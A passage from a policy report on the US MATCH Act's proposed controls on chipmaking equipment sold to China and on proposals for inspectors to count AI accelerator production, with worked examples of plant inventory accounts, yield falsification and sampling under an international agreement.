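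The legal basis resembles the one BIS used for Korean memory. The United States could claim authority over foreign machines that contain any controlled American content or a chip presumed to be made with American technology. Almost every modern machine contains such a chip. The United States could also restrict the American parts that foreign machines need. For example, many of ASML's DUV light sources come from Cymer, its subsidiary in San Diego.

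The rewritten versions add a clause that could weaken these provisions. It says that nothing in the bill directs the agencies to enact unilateral controls that allies do not match in practice. The clause is probably meant to protect American toolmakers from rules their competitors don't face. But an administration that wanted to avoid a fight with the Netherlands could cite it as a reason not to act, even though another part of the bill orders it to.

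### The case for controlling machines

Lithography machines are much easier to count than chips. ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026) reports that ASML sold 48 EUV and 279 DUV systems worldwide in 2025. Even if half the DUV machines had gone to China, inspectors would have had to track only about 140. ASML and Nikon are the only established makers of immersion machines, and China has no equivalent in high-volume production.

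According to 葉 (2026) in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, Ricketts argues that keeping advanced equipment out of China is necessary to stop it from building its own chip industry. The argument is strongest for lithography because, without EUV, SMIC needs more DUV machines for each wafer and has to keep them very precisely aligned.

A sales ban alone would not affect machines that are already in China. A servicing ban would, because lithography machines need regular calibration and replacement parts. How quickly they would stop working is unknown, but a simple model shows what it depends on. If a share *f* of the machines develops a fault each month that only the supplier can fix, the share still working after *t* months is

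share still working = (1 − f)^t

If 2% of the working machines failed each month, 78% would still be working after a year and 62% after two. If 5% failed each month, 54% would be working after a year and 29% after two. Both rates are invented. Chinese chipmakers could slow the decline by stockpiling parts, taking them from broken machines and hiring engineers with ASML experience. A machine can also lose accuracy while it keeps running, which would lower yield before it lowered the number of wafers processed.

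### The objections from Europe

The Dutch government mainly objects to the United States dictating its policy. It told Politico in November that the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc (2026), *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it" (Xinhua (2026), *Roundup*). Prime Minister Rob Jetten also called the bill unnecessary, given existing rules and agreements. The Netherlands had joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on chip supply chains, only in June, and the dispute continued alongside it (Martindale (2026), *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*).

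The European Commission agrees with the Dutch. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, voiced serious concerns about the bill on 30 November, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). People's Daily is Chinese state media and has an interest in publicising disputes between allies, but the Associated Press and Dutch outlets report the same objections.

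According to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML exposes ‘America First’ tech* (Ma, 2026), the Dutch government plans to respond to the bill, if it becomes law, by asking Washington not to enforce it and considering countermeasures with the EU. Dutch opposition is a practical problem as well as a diplomatic one. The United States can punish ASML for a sale it discovers, but it would find violations much more easily with help from Dutch customs officers and access to Dutch export records.

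Estimates of the cost to ASML vary:

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Morningstar | €5–7 billion of sales in China at risk |
| *Het Financieele Dagblad* | up to $9 billion of sales at risk |
| JPMorgan | 10% less revenue in 2028 |

The Morningstar figure comes from ABC News, the second figure from IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), and JPMorgan's from 葉. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026. A fifth of its 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion would be €6.5 billion, so Morningstar's figure is close to ASML's total sales there. The actual loss should be smaller, because Morningstar also thinks ASML could sell most of those machines elsewhere. Demand from AI companies makes this plausible for now, but it might not hold in a downturn.

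Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron could also lose business, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Tokyo Electron is the most relevant to packaging because it sells the TSV etchers that current US controls don't cover. Japan's position on those tools matters as much as the Netherlands'.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says the bill would speed up China's development of competing machines (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). Nieuws.nl's *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod* (2026) also reports his criticism. Dassen is repeating the self-reliance argument, and his company would lose sales under the bill. The argument is weaker for lithography than for packaging, because China would find it hardest to catch up in lithography.

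### Tracking machines or tracking packages

| | Machines | Parts and servicing | Accelerator packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | two for immersion lithography, a few more for etching and deposition | the toolmakers and their specialist suppliers | four main Chinese packagers and many smaller ones |
| Number of items | 279 DUV machines sold worldwide in 2025 | far more, many of them small | about 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate |
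| Visibility after sale | good, because they are large, fixed and regularly serviced | poor for loose parts, better for parts an engineer installs | poor once they leave the factory |
| Time until output falls | years for a sales ban | months or years, depending on spares | about two months, if anyone could stop the work |

Machines are easier to track, but counting them gives little indication of how many accelerators China makes. Suppose one immersion machine exposes 200 wafers an hour for 20 hours a day, and each 7 nm-class wafer needs 40 immersion exposures. The machine can then do the immersion work for 3,000 wafers a month. At the illustrative yield used earlier for the Ascend 950, each wafer provides the logic for 39 packages, so one machine could support about 1.4 million packages a year. That is close to Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei's entire output in 2026.

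The true figure could easily be several times lower, but the conclusion would be the same. Huawei's accelerators need the equivalent of a handful of lithography machines, and SMIC already has many more, most of which make other chips. If new sales stopped, SMIC could move capacity from phone chips to Ascends. A sales ban would therefore limit the growth of China's chip industry long before it limited the number of Ascends. Only a ban on servicing or parts could reduce SMIC's existing capacity.

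Memory limits Huawei's best chips more than logic does, so over the next year or two the bill would probably affect accelerators most directly by denying CXMT the tools to convert its DRAM lines to HBM. The April 2026 changes matter because, if packaging companies could still buy those tools, CXMT could send its wafers to them for stacking.

Unlike tracking machine sales, tracking packages measures accelerators directly and would show whether a company was shipping chips with HBM or slower memory. But it requires access to Chinese factories or reliable records from them, and the United States has neither. Machine sales are easier to track because the United States can use existing law to make suppliers outside China report them.

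Refusing all servicing would also cut off information about Chinese plants. Engineers who visit a plant know which machines it has, whether they are running and sometimes what has changed. The later versions of the bill require a licence for servicing but do not require BIS to refuse applications, so BIS could allow some basic maintenance in return for regular reports. That would reduce China's output less than a ban, but it would preserve one of the few ways to observe its factories.

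The MATCH Act's long warning period is another weakness. Chinese companies had only 29 days to stockpile Samsung's memory between the announcement of the HBM control and its compliance date. The MATCH Act would give them between 150 and 300 days, in addition to the months since April 2026. New lithography machines would be hard to stockpile in large numbers, because ASML cannot build them as fast as Samsung can ship memory it already has in stock. Spare parts are easier to store, and a large stock of them would delay the effect of a servicing ban.

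### The bill in December 2026

The defence bill is the MATCH Act's best route into law because Congress passes one every year. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the two chambers' negotiated text. It includes the MATCH Act and two other bills on chip exports, although IO+ reported the same day that Senator Ruben Gallego thought the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027.

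The House Rules Committee was due to take up the defence bill on 9 December, with final votes in both chambers to follow, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the controls within days. Boero (2026) reported in *Le géant européen ASML s'oppose au MATCH Act et s'inquiète des restrictions* that Sjoerdsma was travelling to Washington that day to lobby against the controls and that ASML had publicly opposed the bill.

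According to news reports in late November and early December, allies would still have 150 days to align, but Baumgartner's June amendment gives them 240. If the president signs the bill on 31 December, the 150-day deadline would fall on 30 May 2027 and the 240-day one on 28 August. The White House has told European officials that the bill is Congress's initiative, according to 葉, so it is unclear how hard the administration would press allies before the deadline.

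## Proposals to verify chip production under an international agreement

US export controls are meant to keep chipmaking machines, memory and finished chips out of China. If China and the United States agreed to limit AI development, they could instead let inspectors count the accelerators each country makes. The researchers who propose this mostly want to stop anyone from developing dangerously capable AI, so their rules would apply to TSMC and Nvidia as well as to SMIC and Huawei.

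Koopmanschap and Barten argue that an international agreement must ensure that monitored data centres follow the rules, that every new chip goes to a monitored data centre, and that existing chips are found. Counting the chips that factories produce is one way to track new ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require a factory to stop making AI chips if inspectors could not track them, and would let the governing countries cap annual output.

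### Six counts from wafer to data centre

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed counting chips on the production lines of advanced fabs and then tracking them through a chain of custody. Each company would record the wafers, and later the dies cut from them, that it received and passed on, and the last holder would be responsible for any that went missing. When a finished chip reached its owner, its serial number would go into a directory.

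Together, the proposals imply six counts:

| Count | Who records it | What inspectors can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers started | foundry | blank wafers and materials bought, machine activity |
| Good logic dies | foundry | wafers started × dies per wafer × yield |
| HBM stacks received | packaging plant | the memory maker's shipments |
| Packages completed | packaging plant | dies and stacks used |
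| Units tested | packaging plant or test company | packages completed |
| Units installed | data-centre owner | working units shipped, by serial number |

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how inspectors could measure production with instruments on chipmaking machines or their power supplies, and check what the factory buys. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that chipmakers record every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof digital ledger, which inspectors would compare with factory output and shipping data.

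Yield is the easiest figure to falsify. Suppose a foundry starts 2,600 wafers of Ascend 950 dies, each with room for 177 dies. If it reports a yield of 45%, inspectors will expect about 207,000 good dies. If the true yield is 50%, the foundry has another 23,000 unreported good dies, enough for 11,500 accelerators.

Turning those dies into Ascend 950DTs, though, would also require 46,000 unrecorded HBM stacks. Counting several components helps because a cheater has to falsify every count by a matching amount. It helps less when one government has influence over every company in the chain, as China's does over SMIC, CXMT and the packagers, because the companies can agree on the false numbers. Inspectors would then have to check the goods as well as the paperwork.

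The method works badly for accelerators without HBM, such as the Ascend 950PR, because shipments of ordinary memory would reveal little. *An International Agreement* expects inspectors to recognise AI chips by their large amounts of HBM and their circuits for matrix multiplication, but for a 950PR they would have to rely on the circuits. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that a chip's design or an independent teardown can reveal its performance.

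### Balancing one plant's account

Suppose a packaging plant makes an accelerator with two logic dies and four HBM stacks. All the numbers for its quarterly account are invented:

| | HBM stacks | Logic dies |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 420,000 | 205,000 |
| In 90,000 finished packages | 360,000 | 180,000 |
| In 9,000 failed packages | 36,000 | 18,000 |
| In 1,500 extra packages still on the line or in repair | 6,000 | 3,000 |
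| Returned to the supplier as faulty | 3,000 | 500 |
| Added to stock | 12,000 | 3,500 |
| Unexplained | 3,000 | 0 |

The plant received 60,000 more stacks than it put into finished packages, enough for 15,000 accelerators. Scrap, stock, repairs and returns account for all but 3,000 of those stacks, or 0.7% of the total received. The US licence exception for older HBM allows a discrepancy of up to 1%. With a similar tolerance, this plant could lose 3,000 stacks every quarter without having to explain it, enough for 3,000 accelerators a year.

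If someone had removed whole accelerators, two logic dies would be missing for every four memory stacks. Only stacks are missing, so a counting error or the diversion of loose memory is more likely.

False scrap would be harder to notice. The plant reports that 9,000 of its 99,000 packages failed, a yield of 91%. If the true yield was 95%, only 4,950 failed, and the plant could secretly ship the other 4,050 as working accelerators. The account would still balance. Inspectors would therefore need physical evidence for each innocent explanation:

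| Explanation | What would distinguish it from diversion |
|---|---|
| Scrap | the failed packages themselves, which inspectors can count and test before watching their destruction |
| Stock | a count of the storeroom on a date that the plant did not choose |
| Rework | serial numbers that show the same package entering and leaving repair, so that nobody counts it twice |
| Returns | the memory maker's own record of receiving the faulty stacks |
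| Late deliveries | shipping dates, and a matching correction in the next quarter |

*An International Agreement* would count defective chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, and would ban salvaging parts from them without permission. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem because, as Baker notes, a nuclear plant's inventory can include rejected material and scrap in many forms.

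### Inside a packaging plant

The proposals describe inspections of fabs and data centres in more detail than inspections of packaging plants, but most of the methods would also work at packaging plants. Inspectors would compare the building with its declared floor plan, because a hidden room could contain another assembly line. They would also look for undeclared machines. Baker includes both checks in a hypothetical inspection system for fabs, with visits at short notice and random times, but does not recommend the system as policy. Al Ramiah and colleagues want an international register of chipmaking equipment that includes hybrid bonders and tools for HBM and CoWoS-type packaging. Inspectors could use it to find out which machines to expect.

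A full count would be slow. Baker cites the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, as saying that up to 10 inspectors might need 7 to 14 days to verify the inventory of a large one, and facilities tend to shut down while they do it. A packaging plant would lose a lot of output if it stopped for that long every quarter. Cameras on the storeroom, the scrap area and the exits could cover the time between visits, and random sampling could replace most of the counting. Baker gives a formula for the sample size:

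sample size = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − M/N)

Here *N* is the number of items, *M* is the number of false ones and *p* is the desired chance of finding at least one false item. Suppose the plant has replaced 4,050 of its 9,000 failed packages with dummies. An inspector who tests four at random has a 90% chance of finding a dummy. If there are 90 dummies, the inspector has to test about 230 for the same chance. Sampling is therefore much better at catching large frauds than small ones, and it only works if the plant has kept its scrap.

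The sources also cite the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned US and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, as a precedent. According to *An International Agreement*, inspectors could watch the exits of former missile factories for thirteen years, weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile and sometimes X-ray it. They did not have to enter the factory. Monitoring a packaging plant from outside would protect its secrets too, but chips are much easier to smuggle than missiles. The 3,000 missing stacks would cover only a third of a square metre.

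Finished chips are easier to track than loose dies and memory stacks because they often have serial numbers burned into them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) proposes that inspectors match these numbers to declared inventories and examine a sample of chips partway through production. Loose dies and stacks would need their own identifiers, or at least sealed and numbered trays, because otherwise a plant could show inspectors the same parts twice.

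Inspectors at the data centre would check that the number of chips and their serial numbers match the declaration. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how someone could fake such a visit. US prosecutors alleged in a 2026 indictment that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China, and that one of them impersonated an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection. The paper recommends that companies name their representatives in advance and that inspectors check their credentials on arrival.

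Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could sample enough installed chips to catch very large training runs, assuming 10 million chips worldwide. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a more recent count of 20.2 million chips, which would roughly double the number of inspectors needed. Factories would require additional inspectors.

Trade secrets are a serious obstacle because inspectors need some of them. Anyone who knows how many packages a plant completed and how many passed testing can calculate its yield, which would be valuable to a competitor. Neither TSMC nor SMIC would want foreign inspectors to learn it. An agreement could let inspectors read production records on site without copying them, and could have cameras face storage areas instead of machines. Shavit suggests moving sampled chips to a neutral site for examination, which would keep inspectors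 away from the owner's other equipment. None of these measures would hide the yield from inspectors, so companies would have to trust the inspectors not to share it.

### Does monitoring need a concentrated industry?

The case for production monitoring rests on the small number of companies that make advanced logic chips, HBM and EUV machines. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that there are so few factories and suppliers that inspectors could track every new chip, and governments could halt production if tracking failed. Shavit was more cautious about the plants that cut and package the wafers, because they were less concentrated than the chip factories. In 2023 fewer than two dozen facilities worldwide could make chips at 14 nm or below.

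Chinese packaging and memory plants are making the industry even less concentrated. If China consents to inspections, having more plants to inspect mostly adds to the cost. The IAEA monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities, far more than the number of packaging plants in China, so an inspectorate could cover all the plants that handle accelerators.

Undeclared plants are the larger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten think a fab capable of making frontier AI chips would today be too large and complex to keep secret. That argument is much weaker for packaging. A packaging line needs less space than a fab, it needs no lithography machine as rare as ASML's, and most of its tools are sold openly. As Chinese toolmakers improve, a register based on foreign suppliers' records will also miss more machines.

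A secret packaging line would still need logic dies. If inspectors had a reliable count of the good dies from SMIC's and Huawei's fabs, they could accept some uncertainty about the number of packaging plants. The fabs are therefore the most important places to inspect in China, and falsely reported yields there would undermine verification the most. The fabs also depend on immersion DUV machines from ASML and Nikon. Front-end production in China is still concentrated enough to monitor, even if back-end production becomes too dispersed.

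HBM is harder to track if packaging companies also start to stack the memory dies. SK Hynix ships finished stacks to TSMC, so both companies record the number of stacks delivered. If JCET or Tongfu receives wafers from CXMT, stacks the dies and packages them at one site, no stacks pass between companies and there is no delivery to record. Inspectors would have to count DRAM dies instead, and distinguish those meant for HBM from those meant for ordinary products.

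An agreement would also have to cover parts that companies already hold. If Huawei had the roughly 3 million foreign HBM stacks that the stockpile estimates leave unaccounted for, and declared none, it could build 375,000 Ascend 910Cs without affecting any later count of memory production.

### What the authors think is feasible

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs, including inventory audits, as highly feasible within a year. It gives the same rating to using intelligence agencies to find unregistered plants. Tracking raw materials and components gets a medium rating and would take one to three years. The ratings assume that governments strongly support the agreement, and the report leaves many details of production tracking to future work.

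Koopmanschap and Barten judge their system technically sufficient for now, but they leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. They also don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home. This question is central to production counts because each government would have the most to gain from helping its own companies cheat. Their verdict is therefore best read as applying only to countries willing to cooperate with the count.

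Of the eight proposals compared, six include production tracking but only three include inspections of chip fabs. *An International Agreement* leaves the monitoring methods and the definitions of an AI chip and a production facility to an annex that nobody has written. An inspectorate would also need a shared ledger, a way to identify loose dies and stacks, and rules on how large a discrepancy to tolerate.

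Most of this verification is administrative work, unlike proposals to build monitoring into the chips themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports estimates that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Ansari warns that by then, chip production may no longer be concentrated enough for hardware rules to work. Counting wafers and packages could start much earlier.

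Baker recommends starting with an incomplete system that governments can expand later, because the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. A trial at one willing packaging company, such as Amkor, would be a cheap way to begin. It would show how large the unexplained difference normally is at a compliant plant. Without that figure, inspectors can't tell whether 3,000 missing stacks are suspicious.

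### Estimating Chinese output from outside

No agreement exists, so for now anyone who wants to know how many accelerators China makes has to infer it:

| Evidence | What it can show | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Company filings | revenue, new plants, dependence on one customer | prices and customers are often secret |
| Tool imports | capacity to make, stack or package chips | buyers may use the tools for other products or leave them idle |
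| Satellite images | construction and expansion of plants | the products inside are invisible |
| Teardowns | who made the parts, and how many each package contains | a few samples say nothing about totals |

A packaging company's revenue filings don't show how many chips it packaged unless the price per chip is known. SJ Semiconductor earned 2.08 billion yuan from multi-die packaging in 2024. If all of that revenue came from accelerators, the company packaged about a million at a hypothetical price of 2,000 yuan each, or 520,000 at 4,000 yuan. An outsider who doesn't know the real price could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

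Tool imports give only a loose upper limit on chip production because they reflect capacity rather than output. This is true even of sales of through-silicon via (TSV) etchers and bonders, which are more informative than sales of lithography machines.

Satellite images are better for finding a factory than for identifying what it makes. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests using satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that a fab has shut down, which is much easier than estimating how many chips a working fab produces. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that looked for data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Large data centres have distinctive cooling equipment, but an advanced packaging plant probably looks like any other electronics factory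 from above.

Errors grow when analysts combine several uncertain figures. Suppose an analyst knows SMIC's wafer output to within 30%, its yield to within 30%, the share of wafers used for Ascend chips to within 50% and the packaging yield to within 10%. If these errors are independent, the estimate is uncertain by about 66%. If all four figures are too low, true output could be 2.8 times the estimate.

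Real forecasts have differed by more than that. Patel and colleagues' forecast of Huawei's 2026 output and Epoch AI's differ fivefold, and nobody can measure the error in either without a reliable production figure from Huawei. Worldwide, Epoch AI could trace only 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners.

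Outside estimates are therefore too rough to catch a plant that diverts 1% of its memory, but they could expose a government that declared 300,000 accelerators when it had made 1.5 million. They could also help find undeclared plants, which is where nuclear inspections have failed. Baker found no case in which a country diverted a significant amount of nuclear material from a declared facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. But the IAEA has investigated secret facilities in four countries, and in three of them it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies. A secret packaging line in China would be hard to see from above, so the first sign would more likely come from an employee or from a bonder delivered to an unfamiliar address.
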